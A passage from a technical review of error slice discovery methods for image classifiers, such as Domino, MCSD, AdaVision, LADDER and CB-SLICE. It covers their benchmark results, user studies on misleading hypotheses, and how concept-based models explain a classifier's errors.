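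The choice of embedding also mattered. When the researchers replaced CLIP with the tested model's internal activity, Domino's discovery rate on drawn shapes rose from 0.64 to 0.80. The Domino study found the reverse on ordinary photos, so no embedding seems to be best everywhere. The researchers suggest that CLIP suits photos better because it was trained mostly on pictures from the web.

The settings also had a large effect. In a separate set of 20 models used for tuning, Domino's discovery rate was 0.48 with γ = 5, 0.72 with γ = 10 and 0.60 with γ = 20. Spotlight's was 0.88 with a minimum size of 1% or 2% of the data, but about half that with 0.5% or 4%. Developers can't tune the settings this way on an ordinary model, because they would already need to know its faults.

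Methods often failed by merging several faults into one group. This accounted for 57% of the images in the faults that PlaneSpot missed. The researchers looked at PlaneSpot's two-dimensional maps for ten of the worst cases and could easily see the faults as separate groups in eight of them. The clustering algorithm had missed this separation, which suggests that a person looking at the map might sometimes do better.

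### Slices whose members are neighbours

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, propose a measure of coherence that doesn't need labelled slices. They link every example to its ten nearest neighbours in an embedding such as CLIP's, then calculate

$$MC(\hat S)=\frac{1}{|\hat S|}\sum_{i,j\in\hat S}q_{ij}$$

where *q<sub>ij</sub>* is 1 if example *j* is one of the ten nearest neighbours of example *i*, and 0 otherwise. The result is the average number of each member's ten neighbours that are also in the slice. If an average of six of the ten are in the slice, it scores 6.

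The idea is that images lie on a curved surface, or manifold, within the embedding space. Two points on opposite sides of a fold can be close in a straight line but far apart along the surface, and short links between neighbours follow the surface better than a straight line does. As a check, Yu and colleagues narrowed groups of CelebA photos by hair colour and sex, and compactness rose every time. Variance, a measure of overall spread, should have fallen, but it was higher for blond men (39.6) than for all blond people (36.2).

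Their discovery method, MCSD, looks for a slice with both high loss and high compactness. It gives each example a weight *w<sub>i</sub>* between 0 and 1 and solves

$$\max_{w}\;\sum_i w_i\ell_i+\lambda\sum_{i,j}w_iw_jq_{ij}\quad\text{with}\quad\sum_i w_i\le\alpha n$$

where λ sets the importance of compactness and α limits the slice to a fraction of the *n* examples. The examples with the highest weights form the slice. Because MCSD uses losses instead of predicted classes, it also works on models that locate objects. In driving scenes, it found that a detector did worse on pedestrians and traffic lights at night. It doesn't write descriptions, so a person has to recognise the pattern.

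Yu and colleagues tested four methods on the 886 settings from the Domino benchmark that are publicly available, all of them with photos. These are the average precision-at-10 scores, in per cent:

| Method | Correlation (520 settings) | Rare (118) | Noisy label (248) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |

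MCSD's precision averaged about 53% and Domino's about 43%, weighted by the number of settings. MCSD also had the highest compactness, as expected of a method that maximises it. The precision scores are better evidence because they rely on separate labels.

PlaneSpot came last here after coming first on SpotCheck. One possible reason is that Yu and colleagues used CLIP embeddings for the methods they compared, whereas PlaneSpot originally used the tested model's internal activity. The scoring also differed. A developer who relies on either table alone could pick a method that does badly on a different kind of fault.

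### Real faults that count as misses

Yu and colleagues also ran MCSD on a hair-colour classifier with no planted fault. Among people who were not blond, MCSD returned a slice of women in vintage styles. The classifier's accuracy was 75.7% on this slice, compared with 98.2% on all people who were not blond. CelebA has no label for vintage style, so a benchmark built from its labels would have counted the slice as a failure by MCSD, even though the classifier did much worse on it.

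Domino's 36% figure may therefore underestimate how often it finds something real. Synthetic models avoid this problem, and scores on them are often higher. But their errors come from a random number generator, so these scores don't measure how well a method finds errors that a neural network has learned to make.

The benchmark can also contain planted slices that are not faults. When Yu and colleagues checked the public settings, they found that the models did better than average on some of the supposed error slices. A method is correct to ignore such slices, so the team used only the worst-performing slice in each setting.

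Repairing a model can give evidence about its errors that doesn't depend on planted slices. Among blond people, MCSD had found a slice of men. Yu and colleagues added photos of blond men and photos from the vintage slice to the training data, then retrained the classifier. Its accuracy on the worst-performing labelled group rose from 37.8% to 59.8%, while adding the same number of random photos raised it only to 42.4%. The groups in this test came from CelebA's labels, so the result supports the finding about blond men but doesn't directly test the one about vintage styles.

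### Ten examples and the rest of the slice

If a planted slice has 500 images and a method returns just ten of them, its precision-at-10 is 1.0, although it has found only 2% of the slice. The ten may also be unrepresentative. In cases described in the SpotCheck paper, Domino had to find people wearing glasses and returned men wearing glasses. Every returned image was in the planted slice, but a user might wrongly conclude that the model was biased against men.

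*GH-ESD* (2025) explains that researchers have mostly accepted this limitation because a method may split one planted slice into several groups or merge several slices into one, so a score for completeness depends on how they match groups to slices. *CB-SLICE* (2026), which describes slices with named concepts, reports both precision-at-10 and the share of the planted slice that the best-matching group contains. Yu and colleagues report average precision, which covers the whole ranking. On noisy-label slices, MCSD's average precision was 38.4% and its precision-at-10 was 60.6%, so the top of its ranking held a much higher share of examples from the slice than the rest did.

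Taking the best match among the returned slices raises scores further. Suppose two properties have a correlation of 0.2 and each appears in half the images. Each mismatched group, such as people with glasses and no necktie, makes up a fifth of the data. A random list of ten images would contain two from that group on average, but the best of ten random lists would contain about four, so a precision-at-10 of 0.4 is little better than chance for a slice this large. A developer also has no labels to show which of the ten lists is best.

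### Planted faults and natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones because experimenters have to make them strong enough for a model to learn. The SpotCheck researchers tried several methods on 50 sets of planned faults. Reversing all the labels within each fault worked every time. Reversing 50% of them produced the intended faults in 36 sets, and reversing 30% did so in only 5. Leaving the images out of training never worked, because the networks still recognised squares in combinations they had not seen. The remaining tests therefore rely on severe mislabelling, which is probably not how most natural faults arise.

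The Domino benchmark uses milder changes, but it keeps only models whose accuracy drops by at least 10 points. Its slices also come from existing labels, which probably makes them easier to recognise and name. No study here compares planted and natural faults of the same size, so the effect on success rates is unknown.

Some natural faults do show up in the same kinds of map. Earlier work had found that an ImageNet model recognised tench, a freshwater fish, partly from the hands of people holding the fish, which suggested that the model would fail on tench without people. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* examines this model with PlaneSpot's two-dimensional map. The model did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in people's hands, but worse on tench underwater. The researchers then tested the model on new photos of each kind from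 Google Images, and the results confirmed that its weakness was tench underwater, not all tench without people.

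## What people concluded from groups of misclassified photos

A slice discovery method returns groups of photos, and a person usually has to work out what the photos in each group have in common. That person can be wrong even if the method did well on a benchmark. Johnson and colleagues tested how often this happens, using a model with no planted faults. They showed 15 people groups of photos from Domino, PlaneSpot or a random sample of the model's errors, and asked them to describe where the model did badly. About half of the descriptions the team could check were correct.

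The team took a ResNet-18, a small neural network pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it further to recognise objects in COCO photos. They used only 15% of the photos for training, to leave the slice discovery methods plenty of unseen photos to search. The study covered aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Each search used only photos containing one of these objects, so every error was a failure to detect that object. Each of the three sources supplied four slices for each of the five objects, making 60 slices in total.

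All the participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 slices, four from each source, without knowing which source was which. They first looked at 40 random photos of the object to get a sense of the data. Then they saw the 20 top-ranked photos in a slice, with the errors outlined in red. They described one group of photos they thought the model did badly on, marked the displayed photos that fit the description, and rated how hard the description was to write. Three people described each slice, which gave 180 hypotheses.

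### Checking the hypotheses

The team checked each hypothesis on up to 40 matching photos, because finding every match for all 180 hypotheses would have been too slow. To find them, they used CLIP to rank photos of the object by their similarity to the description, then looked through the top 80. They used a written guide to settle unclear cases. For example, a photo matched "people feeding a giraffe" only if it showed at least one person and either the person was holding food or the giraffe had food in its mouth. The labellers didn't know which source had produced the slice or how the model had done on the photos.

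The team then compared the model's accuracy on the matching photos with its accuracy on the 100 photos closest to a plain phrase such as "a photo of broccoli". They called a hypothesis correct if the two accuracies differed by more than 20 points. They could check only 136 hypotheses because they found fewer than 15 matching photos for the other 44.

Of these, 73% were correct when participants had seen slices from Domino, 49% with PlaneSpot and 35% with random errors. Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, and it remained so at thresholds from 10 to 40 points. The same four researchers had developed PlaneSpot, so they had no obvious reason to favour Domino.

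People shown random errors still formed a correct hypothesis about a third of the time. Some weaknesses may be common enough to appear in almost any sample of errors, so a developer could find them by looking through mistakes, without a slice discovery method.

### Coherent slices and correct hypotheses

The participants found slices from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random errors. On average, they marked about 13 of the 20 photos shown from a slice as matching their description, compared with 8.8 for random errors. Both methods therefore produced more coherent groups, as intended.

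But coherence didn't predict whether a hypothesis was correct. Among hypotheses from the two methods, the correlation between the number of matching photos and the performance gap was only 0.08 and not significant. When at least 15 of the 20 photos matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses from the two methods, so trusting the more coherent slices would have hardly helped a developer in this study. The analysis covered fewer than 90 hypotheses, so it could have missed a weak relationship.

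Researchers had often judged their methods by coherence. Johnson and colleagues note that d'Eon and colleagues argued for their method, Spotlight, partly because the examples within a competing method's slices seemed to have little in common.

The participants also disagreed with each other. The three people who described each slice from Domino and PlaneSpot gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the slices. For one of these, all three wrote that the model did badly on broccoli on pizza. For 30% of the slices, all three descriptions were different. The scoring was lenient, because two descriptions counted as equivalent if either of two annotators thought they were.

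The instructions may have caused some of this disagreement. In a pilot study, participants often joined two groups with an "or", such as giraffes in silhouette or giraffes with another striped animal. The main study asked for a single group, so two people who saw the same two patterns could have each described a different one. Two different hypotheses about a slice can also both be correct.

### Twenty failures in the snow

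Johnson and colleagues think coherent slices mislead people because slice discovery methods select errors, as with the snowy stop signs earlier. In another invented example, a model recognises the object in 80% of 2,000 photos and is equally accurate with and without snow. Snow appears in 200 of the photos, so the model fails on 40 of those. A slice discovery method groups these 40 failures and displays 20 of them.

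All 20 photos show snow, so the slice is perfectly coherent, and a user concludes that the model fails in snow. This hypothesis is false because the model is right on 160 of the 200 snowy photos, or 80%, which is the same as its overall accuracy, so the performance gap is zero. If the method had displayed 20 snowy photos at random, about four would have been errors.

The same data could produce many slices like this. If 300 of the photos show night scenes, about 60 of the model's 400 errors will be among them, and a method could also return 20 of those errors. Users learn nothing about the other photos from how well a description fits the displayed ones.

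A real slice may include some photos the model classified correctly, and most of the checked hypotheses from Domino were correct, so this selection effect doesn't make every slice misleading. The study also didn't measure how many of the false hypotheses the effect caused. But Gao, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models*, give an example that fits the explanation. One of Domino's slices led to the description "a woman sitting on a chair holding a broom". When they collected new photos that matched it, a large ImageNet classifier failed on only 10% of them, so the performance gap can't be more than 10 points.

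Later methods can have the same problem. Yu and colleagues define the task as finding slices with an above-average loss that are as coherent as possible, and the 20 snowy failures meet both conditions. *CB-SLICE* builds its slices only from errors. This probably helps it isolate planted faults, but someone still has to find the matching photos that the model classified correctly before concluding that it does worse on the whole group.

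User studies can also miss false hypotheses. *HiBug2* (2025) asked participants which of two methods they preferred. One criterion was coherence, and another was partly about whether a slice matched the failures they expected. A false hypothesis about snow could do well on both, because most people would expect snow to cause failures.

### How much the results depend on the check

CLIP tends to pick clear, typical views of an object, which are easier for the model. The model detected the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photos closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all the broccoli photos. Johnson and colleagues compared one set of retrieved photos with another so that this bias would roughly cancel out. If it doesn't, the check can give the wrong result. For example, a hypothesis about broccoli would count as correct if the model detected 67% of the matching broccoli, even though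 that is better than its overall rate of 58%.

The team therefore tried two other checks. One compared the same matching photos with all photos of the object. The other also changed the search, ranking photos by how much better they fit the description than the plain name of the object. For "a giraffe with zebras", an ordinary search may return photos with a prominent giraffe and no zebra. These are the shares of hypotheses that were correct under each check:

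| Check | Random errors | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main method | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
| Comparison with all photos of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Changed search, comparison with all photos | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

Under all three checks, Domino ranked first and random errors ranked last, the difference between them was significant, and coherence did not predict correctness. The overall share of correct hypotheses is much less certain, since it ranges from 37% to 68%.

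The changed search found more relevant photos, but they may have been unusually hard ones. In a small trial with five descriptions, 75% of the photos it returned matched the description, compared with 48% for the ordinary search. The model detected the object in 30% of the matching photos from the changed search and 47% of those from the ordinary one. Small samples add more uncertainty, since with only 15 matching photos, one extra error lowers the measured accuracy by almost seven points.

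The hypotheses are not independent either, because each participant wrote 12 and each slice received three. Statistical tests that ignore this can overstate how certain a difference is. All the participants were students, and they studied one small model on photos of everyday things. A radiologist looking at X-rays might recognise patterns that students would miss, or might be too quick to see familiar ones.

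The display was also fixed, so the students couldn't look up other photos. Several wanted to see more of the model's results, and one suggested retrieving other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was".

### Searching for failures with AdaVision

Gao and colleagues had already built AdaVision, a tool that allows this. A user types a description, such as "stop sign", and CLIP retrieves matching images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images paired with text. The tool runs the model being tested on these images, and the user marks some results as right, wrong or off-topic.

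The next search combines the description with images the user has already marked, giving priority to failures. The tool picks up to three of these images and averages their embeddings with random weights to get *q<sub>i</sub>*. It then mixes this with the embedding of the description, *q<sub>t</sub>*:

$$q=\frac{q_t\sin(\lambda\alpha)+q_i\sin((1-\lambda)\alpha)}{\sin\alpha}$$

Here α is the angle between the two embeddings, and λ is a random number between 0 and 1. At λ = 0 the search uses only the earlier images, and at λ = 1 only the description. In between, it finds images related to both. If failures on stop signs often involve snow, the search should start to return more snowy stop signs, and the user can change the description to "stop sign in snow". A small classifier trained on the user's marks puts likely failures first. GPT-3, an early large language model, suggests new descriptions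 to try.

Forty people who had taken graduate-level courses in machine learning or a related field each tested a model that classified photos, located objects or wrote captions. They spent 15 to 20 minutes testing it on one category with the full tool, and also tested it on another category with a simpler version that searched only for the words they entered. They found nearly twice as many failures with the full tool. With it, 28 of the 40 found at least one description with enough failures to count as a bug, compared with 16 using the simpler version. For example, participants found that a classifier mistook kitchen counters for microwaves, and that Google's commercial object detector missed stop signs partly covered by snow.

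In this study, a bug meant eight or ten failures that fit one description, depending on the task. That count doesn't measure how often the model fails on images that fit the description. A tool that searches five billion images for failures could probably find ten in snowy scenes even if the model usually did well in snow.

Gao and colleagues therefore ran a separate test on new images. They took 30 descriptions from AdaVision, covering six kinds of object, and compared them with descriptions that two automatic methods had written for Domino's slices. For each description, they labelled 50 matching images that AdaVision's users had not seen during testing. The table shows the average failure rates for a large classifier, ViT-H/14, and a smaller one, ResNet-50:

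| Source of the descriptions | ViT-H/14 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| "A photo of" and the object's name | 1.3% | 15.7% |
| Domino, phrases from a template | 8.6% | 20.4% |
| Domino, automatic image captions | 7.3% | 25.5% |
| AdaVision | 28.5% | 56.9% |

The failure rate on photos matching AdaVision's descriptions was about 27 percentage points higher than on general photos for ViT-H/14, and 41 points higher for ResNet-50. Users had developed the descriptions on ViT-H/14 alone, so the weaknesses they found were not unique to that model.

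The comparison isn't entirely fair to Domino, which could search only ImageNet's validation photos and had nobody to interpret its slices. Many of the automatic descriptions made no sense, such as "a photo of setup by banana", and the researchers left those out. In the 2023 study, people wrote the descriptions, so Domino's low scores here may be partly due to bad captions. One of the researchers also produced AdaVision's descriptions for two of the six objects.

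### Repairing the classifier

Gao and colleagues then trained ViT-H/14 on 600 images, 20 for each AdaVision description. For comparison, they trained another copy on 600 general photos of the same objects. They measured accuracy on new images that matched the descriptions, on ImageNet as a whole, and on 19 control topics that might suffer from the repair:

| Extra training images | AdaVision descriptions | ImageNet | Control topics |
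|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 88.4% | 91.3% |
| General photos | 82.5% | 88.5% | 90.8% |
| Photos matching the descriptions | 91.2% | 88.4% | 91.9% |

The team used the control topics to check for side effects. For example, the classifier often called a lemon next to a cup of tea "consommé", and it could have learned to avoid that mistake by rarely predicting consommé. The team therefore also tested it on photos of consommé. Accuracy on the control topics didn't fall.

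The repair raised accuracy on the problem images by 18.6 points, but general photos alone raised it by 9.9, so more than half of the improvement didn't depend on knowing where the model failed. The other 8.7 points are better evidence that the descriptions were useful. On photos from Google Images, the repair also raised accuracy, from 76.7% to 90.6%.

The approach depends on having a large collection of relevant images. Gao and colleagues warn that LAION-5B may not suit medical or satellite images, and that CLIP searches less well with complicated descriptions. To train a model that locates objects on its failures, someone would also have to mark the correct positions first.

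### Testing a snow hypothesis with VISLIX

*VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for checking object detectors, which have to mark where each object is. The tool embeds each detection with its surroundings and clusters the detector's errors. Language models then write an explanation of each cluster. Users can select errors on a map of the embeddings or type a description to create their own slice.

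Six specialists in driver assistance and autonomous driving each used the tool for about 30 minutes. One noticed snow in some of a car detector's errors and searched for "Car in the snow weather". The specialist adjusted the search until it included five false detections and eight missed cars. For this group, the tool calculated the detector's precision as 0.38 and its recall (the share of real cars detected) as 0.27. The specialist concluded that cars covered by snow or branches, or in poor visibility, could cause problems for the detector.

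These figures imply that the slice contained only three correct detections:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{3}{3+5}\approx0.38\qquad\text{recall}=\frac{3}{3+8}\approx0.27$$

The detector's results look much worse on the snow slice than across all the validation photos, where its precision was about 0.80 and its recall about 0.78. But the typed search covers only errors, because the tool generates explanations only for those. It then adds a correct detection only if its embedding is close enough to that of an error. The calculation would omit any other cars the detector found in snow.

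The selection effect could therefore have produced the low scores. The hypothesis may well be true, since snow can hide a car, but testing it would require checking the correct detections for snow too.

The tool's written explanations can also mislead. According to one, a dog detector was mistaking towels and pillows for dogs, but Yan and colleagues thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of a dog or that the towels had hidden some of the dog. The specialists did use the tool to find cars that the original labellers had missed, which is a fault in the data rather than the detector.

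Yan and colleagues also tried to repair a person detector. They chose training photos that resembled eight of its slices and trained it on them for one more pass. Its mean average precision rose from 0.754 to 0.788 or 0.785, depending on how they chose the photos. An extra pass on the original training photos lowered it to 0.727. This suggests the chosen photos helped, but it doesn't show that the explanations of the slices were correct.

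### Showing users the evidence against a hypothesis

Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should retrieve examples that contradict the user's hypothesis. They point out that most tools, including AdaVision, retrieve more examples like those that support it. This can reinforce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice evidence for what one already believes. In the invented example, a user who saw some of the 160 snowy photos that the model got right might quickly drop the hypothesis. The team proposed retrieving contradictory examples as future work and didn't test it.

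Counter-evidence could also mislead users into rejecting a true hypothesis. If the model were right on only 50% of the snowy photos, the hypothesis would be true, but there would still be 100 successes to display. To judge how common the successes are, a user needs to see either the whole group or a random sample of it.

For text, a language model can label the whole group cheaply. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) introduced SemSlicer, which uses a language model to check whether each example in a dataset fits a description. If a developer suspects that a classifier often mistakes harmless comments about Muslims for toxic ones, SemSlicer looks for all the comments about Muslims, whether the classifier got them right or wrong. Yang and colleagues estimate that labelling 6,000 comments this way costs between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with $432 for human labelling.

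SemSlicer was tested on 26 groups that already had labels. A model did significantly worse on seven of these groups. SemSlicer's versions of the groups revealed all seven, with one false alarm, even though its labels were often inaccurate for rare groups.

Inaccurate group labels usually make a real gap in accuracy look smaller. If a classifier is 50% accurate on a group and 80% accurate elsewhere, but 30% of the examples labelled as members don't belong, its measured accuracy on the group will be about 59%. This assumes that the labelling mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If the language model and the classifier tend to make mistakes on the same comments, the measured gap could be too large or too small.

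*GH-ESD* applies a similar idea to images. A model that handles both images and text scores how well each object fits a hypothesis, including objects the detector got right. The method keeps the hypothesis only if errors become more common as the fit improves. In the invented example, the error rate would be about 20% with or without snow, so the method should reject the hypothesis. But its main test looks for the steepest rise within many small groups of objects, and some of those rises could be due to chance. The researchers also tried a stricter version that requires a strong and statistically significant correlation between fit and error.

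## A bird classifier that relied on the background

With the tools described so far, the hypothesis about where a model fails mostly came from a person or from a separate model such as CLIP. Checking it on new photos can confirm that it fits the failures, but it might still have little to do with how the classifier reached its answers. Some researchers therefore use classifiers that predict named properties as a step toward an answer, and take their descriptions from those predictions. Both approaches have been tested on Waterbirds, a collection of images with a known fault.

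Sagawa and colleagues created Waterbirds in 2019 by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. A classifier has to tell waterbirds, such as ducks and gulls, from landbirds. In the training data, 95% of waterbirds appear in front of an ocean or lake and 95% of landbirds in front of a forest, so a classifier that looked only at the background would be right on 95% of the training images. *CB-SLICE* reports how an ordinary neural network did on each combination:

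| Group | Training images | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | 99.4% |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | 83.2% |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | 75.0% |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | 96.1% |

The two known error slices are landbirds on water and waterbirds on land. In the original validation and test images, the background is unrelated to the type of bird. *CB-SLICE* remixed the data to give the validation images the same 95% link between bird and background as the training images. A developer who doesn't know about the link would probably have validation data like this.

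### Testing an image classifier with sentences

CLIP places images and text in the same space, so a classifier trained on CLIP's image embeddings can also take a sentence as input. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023), in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models Using Language*, use this to look for faults without collecting images:

1. Train a classifier on the CLIP embeddings of the training photos.
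2. List attributes that might matter, such as species and places.
3. Combine the attributes into sentences, with several wordings for each combination.
4. Give the classifier the embeddings of these sentences and record the average probability it assigns to the correct class.
5. Sort the combinations and look at those with the lowest probabilities.

It isn't obvious that this should work, because CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the space. Zhang and colleagues found that the embedding of a photo, *x*, differs from that of its caption, *y*, by roughly the same vector *g* for every pair. This vector is also at right angles to the directions in which photos differ from each other. A linear classifier scores a class by taking the dot product of its weights, *w*, with the embedding. If training penalises large weights, *w* ends up with no component along *g*, because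 that direction doesn't help to tell photos apart. The score is then the same for the photo and the caption:

$$w\cdot x=w\cdot(y+g)=w\cdot y+w\cdot g=w\cdot y$$

Real embeddings fit these assumptions only approximately. The team trained a linear classifier to recognise 80 kinds of object in COCO photos. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 on photos but 0.54 on captions. Subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding, and the average text embedding from each caption embedding, raised the caption score to 0.62.

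On Waterbirds, the sentences predicted the classifier's accuracy on real images closely:

| Group | Predicted from sentences | Accuracy on images |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds on land | 32.6% | 32.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.3% | 65.2% |
| Waterbirds on water | 93.1% | 95.5% |
| Landbirds on land | 99.6% | 99.8% |

The agreement was weaker when the team compared performance across many separate combinations of attributes, with a correlation of 0.68. Testing the classifier on 20 artificial images for each combination gave an even lower correlation of 0.59.

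Sentences can also predict failures that don't happen. The team trained a shape classifier on only orange triangles and green squares. The sentences correctly indicated that it would fail on green triangles and orange squares. They also predicted only 50% accuracy on pink triangles, which were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues count this as a correct discovery, but the classifier was right on 98.6% of images of pink triangles. A developer with no images to check would have tried to fix a problem that didn't exist.

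To estimate why the classifier fails, the team measured each attribute's influence on the prediction using its Shapley value. This is the average change in predicted probability when the attribute is added to combinations of the other attributes. "Ocean" raised the probability of "waterbird" by 0.31 on average, and "bamboo forest" lowered it by 0.19. These figures come from the classifier's outputs, but a person chose the attributes. Zhang and colleagues note that some properties, such as texture and orientation, are hard to put into words.

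### Missing attributes in captions and radiology reports

The sentence method needs a classifier built on embeddings like CLIP's and a person to list the attributes. Ghosh, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, describe a method that needs neither. It works through the following steps:

1. Learn a mapping from the classifier's internal activity to a space shared by images and text.
2. For one class, average the mapped activity over the images that the classifier got right, then subtract the average over those it got wrong.
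3. Search a collection of captions or radiology reports for the sentences whose embeddings best match this difference. The team used the top 200 for photos and the top 100 for medical images.
4. Give the sentences to a language model, GPT-4o, which proposes attributes that the failures may lack and writes test sentences for each one.
5. Score every image in the class by its similarity to the test sentences. Images with low scores form a candidate slice, and the method keeps the slice if its error rate is well above that of the whole class.

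In this method, GPT-4o reads only text. The captions retrieved for waterbirds mostly described birds on the ocean, and those for landbirds described birds in bamboo forests. The reports retrieved for collapsed lungs often mentioned chest tubes, which the 2019 X-ray study had already identified.

A language model can also describe relationships that a list of objects would leave out. In an artificial test, every image in one class had a yellow box to the left of a red box. The classifier did badly when this arrangement was missing, and GPT-4o identified the arrangement from the captions.

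The classifier was right on 97.3% of the waterbird images that LADDER scored as showing a bird in flight and 68.6% of the rest. For collapsed lungs, the corresponding classifier was right on about 98% of images scored as having a chest tube and 31% of those scored as lacking one. These gaps may be too large, because the scores come from each classifier's own activity. LADDER picks sentences that match what distinguishes a classifier's successes from its failures, so images that score low on those sentences will tend to be failures, whether or not they really lack a tube. Ghosh and colleagues elsewhere give the classifier's performance on collapsed lungs without tubes as 60.3%, compared with 31% here, although the two figures may not use the same measure.

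The results from recorded information avoid this problem. The team gave GPT-4o the records attached to mammograms, such as the patient's age and the image file's settings, then checked its hypotheses against the recorded values. Accuracy differed by 19.5 points between patients aged 70 or over and younger patients, and by 10 points between two ways of encoding brightness. Radiology reports rarely mention how a file encodes brightness, so searching them would probably not have revealed the second gap.

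### Predicting concepts before the class

In a concept bottleneck model, the description comes from inside the classifier. A concept encoder estimates the probability that each named concept is present, and a label predictor then chooses the class from those estimates alone. For Waterbirds, *CB-SLICE* used 112 concepts describing birds, such as bill colour and size, and added four for the background: "bamboo forest", "forest", "lake" and "ocean". Its label predictor is a single linear layer, so each concept contributes separately to the score, as in the additive pneumonia model.

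Training requires a class label and concept labels for every image. Developers can train the encoder first and then the label predictor (sequential training), or both at once (joint training). When the model makes a mistake, they can overwrite a concept value, such as setting "lake" to absent, and see how the prediction changes. This concept intervention tests the model's own reasoning without editing the photo, which could leave an artefact.

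*CB-SLICE* uses such interventions to find and describe error slices. It starts from the misclassified validation images and scores how much each concept could affect the prediction:

$$T_i=(1-\hat c_i)\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=0}\,\|\,\hat y\big)+\hat c_i\,D_{KL}\big(\hat y_{\hat c_i=1}\,\|\,\hat y\big)$$

Here *ĉ<sub>i</sub>* is the predicted probability that concept *i* is present, *ŷ* is the set of predicted class probabilities, and *ŷ*<sub>*ĉ<sub>i</sub>*=0</sub> is the set predicted after an intervention sets concept *i* to absent. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D<sub>KL</sub>*, measures how different two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they are the same.

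Suppose, with invented numbers, that the encoder gives "lake" a probability of 0.8 and the label predictor treats it as present. The predicted probability of "waterbird" is 0.9, and setting "lake" to absent lowers it to 0.4. The divergence between these two predictions is 0.75. Setting "lake" to present changes nothing, so the score is the 0.2 probability that "lake" is absent times 0.75, or 0.15.

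If the encoder had given the lake a probability of 99%, the same intervention would have produced a score of only 0.0075. The score therefore favours concepts that the encoder predicts with low confidence, and a concept that it predicts wrongly with high confidence may rank low. The score also counts any change in the prediction, whether or not it corrects the mistake.

*CB-SLICE* averages the scores over the misclassified images in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class. It then converts the probabilities of these concepts to log-odds and clusters the errors with a Gaussian mixture similar to Domino's. Two extra training terms encourage the errors in a cluster to have the same true concepts and the same predicted ones. A slice might therefore contain small birds that the encoder classified as medium-sized.

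To describe a slice, the method repeats the intervention calculation but measures the change in an image's probability of belonging to the slice. The concepts that change this probability most become the keywords. Each keyword also shows whether the model predicted the concept as present or absent, and whether that prediction was right.

### The comparison with Domino

The researchers compared *CB-SLICE* with Domino and other methods on four datasets. They report precision-at-10 and purity, the share of a discovered slice's members that belong to the known error slice it matches best. These are the results for jointly trained concept models:

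| Dataset | Domino: precision-at-10 | Domino: purity | *CB-SLICE*: precision-at-10 | *CB-SLICE*: purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.62 | 0.24 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| CelebA faces | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | 0.86 | 0.40 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| Pairs of digits | 0.41 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |

On the sequentially trained Waterbirds model, the precision scores were much closer, at 0.78 for *CB-SLICE* and 0.72 for Domino, but purity was 0.70 for *CB-SLICE* and 0.17 for Domino.

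The purity scores exaggerate the difference between the methods. *CB-SLICE* clusters only the model's errors, while Domino also has to handle the images that the model got right. The published accuracies imply that the jointly trained model made about 95 errors on 3,696 validation images. Of these errors, 30 were landbirds on water and 16 were waterbirds on land. A random group of errors would therefore average about 24% purity for the two known slices, which is as high as Domino's score.

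The number of slices also affects the comparison. *CB-SLICE* divided the errors into ten slices, averaging nine or ten images each, while Domino produced four. If Domino's slices had split the validation images evenly, each would have contained 924 images. The validation set has only 155 landbirds on water, so the purity for that group could not have exceeded 17%. Ten slices also give *CB-SLICE* more chances of a good match by luck.

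Domino's score varies a lot with the setup. *GH-ESD*, using results from earlier papers, lists Domino's precision-at-10 on Waterbirds as 1.00 and LADDER's as 0.86. The advantage of *CB-SLICE* over Domino may be real, since it held up when the researchers changed the network's architecture. A fairer test would give both methods only the errors and have them produce the same number of slices.

### Whether the named concepts explain the errors

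The known slices account for fewer than half of the 95 errors. Another 41 are waterbirds on water, where the background should have helped. The jointly trained model was right on 99.7% of landbirds on land and 80.6% of landbirds on water, so a water background makes mistakes more likely but doesn't usually cause one.

*CB-SLICE* gives a more specific explanation for one slice of misclassified landbirds. The encoder had wrongly predicted "medium size" for these birds. In the dataset, about 94% of the images labelled "medium size" show waterbirds, and nearly all do when the background is also a lake, so the two concepts together push the label predictor strongly towards "waterbird". The comparison methods take their descriptions from outside models, and for a similar slice they highlighted the setting, such as a beach or an ocean.

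The keywords can also show which stage of the model failed. In the digit task, where the model adds two handwritten digits, it often misread a 3 on the right as a 2 and gave a sum of 5 instead of 6. More varied examples of the digit 3 might fix that. For pairs of 2s, the encoder recognised both digits but the label predictor still gave the wrong sum, because the training data contained only 25 such pairs. The obvious fix would be to add more of them. A description such as "images containing a 2" would not distinguish the two faults.

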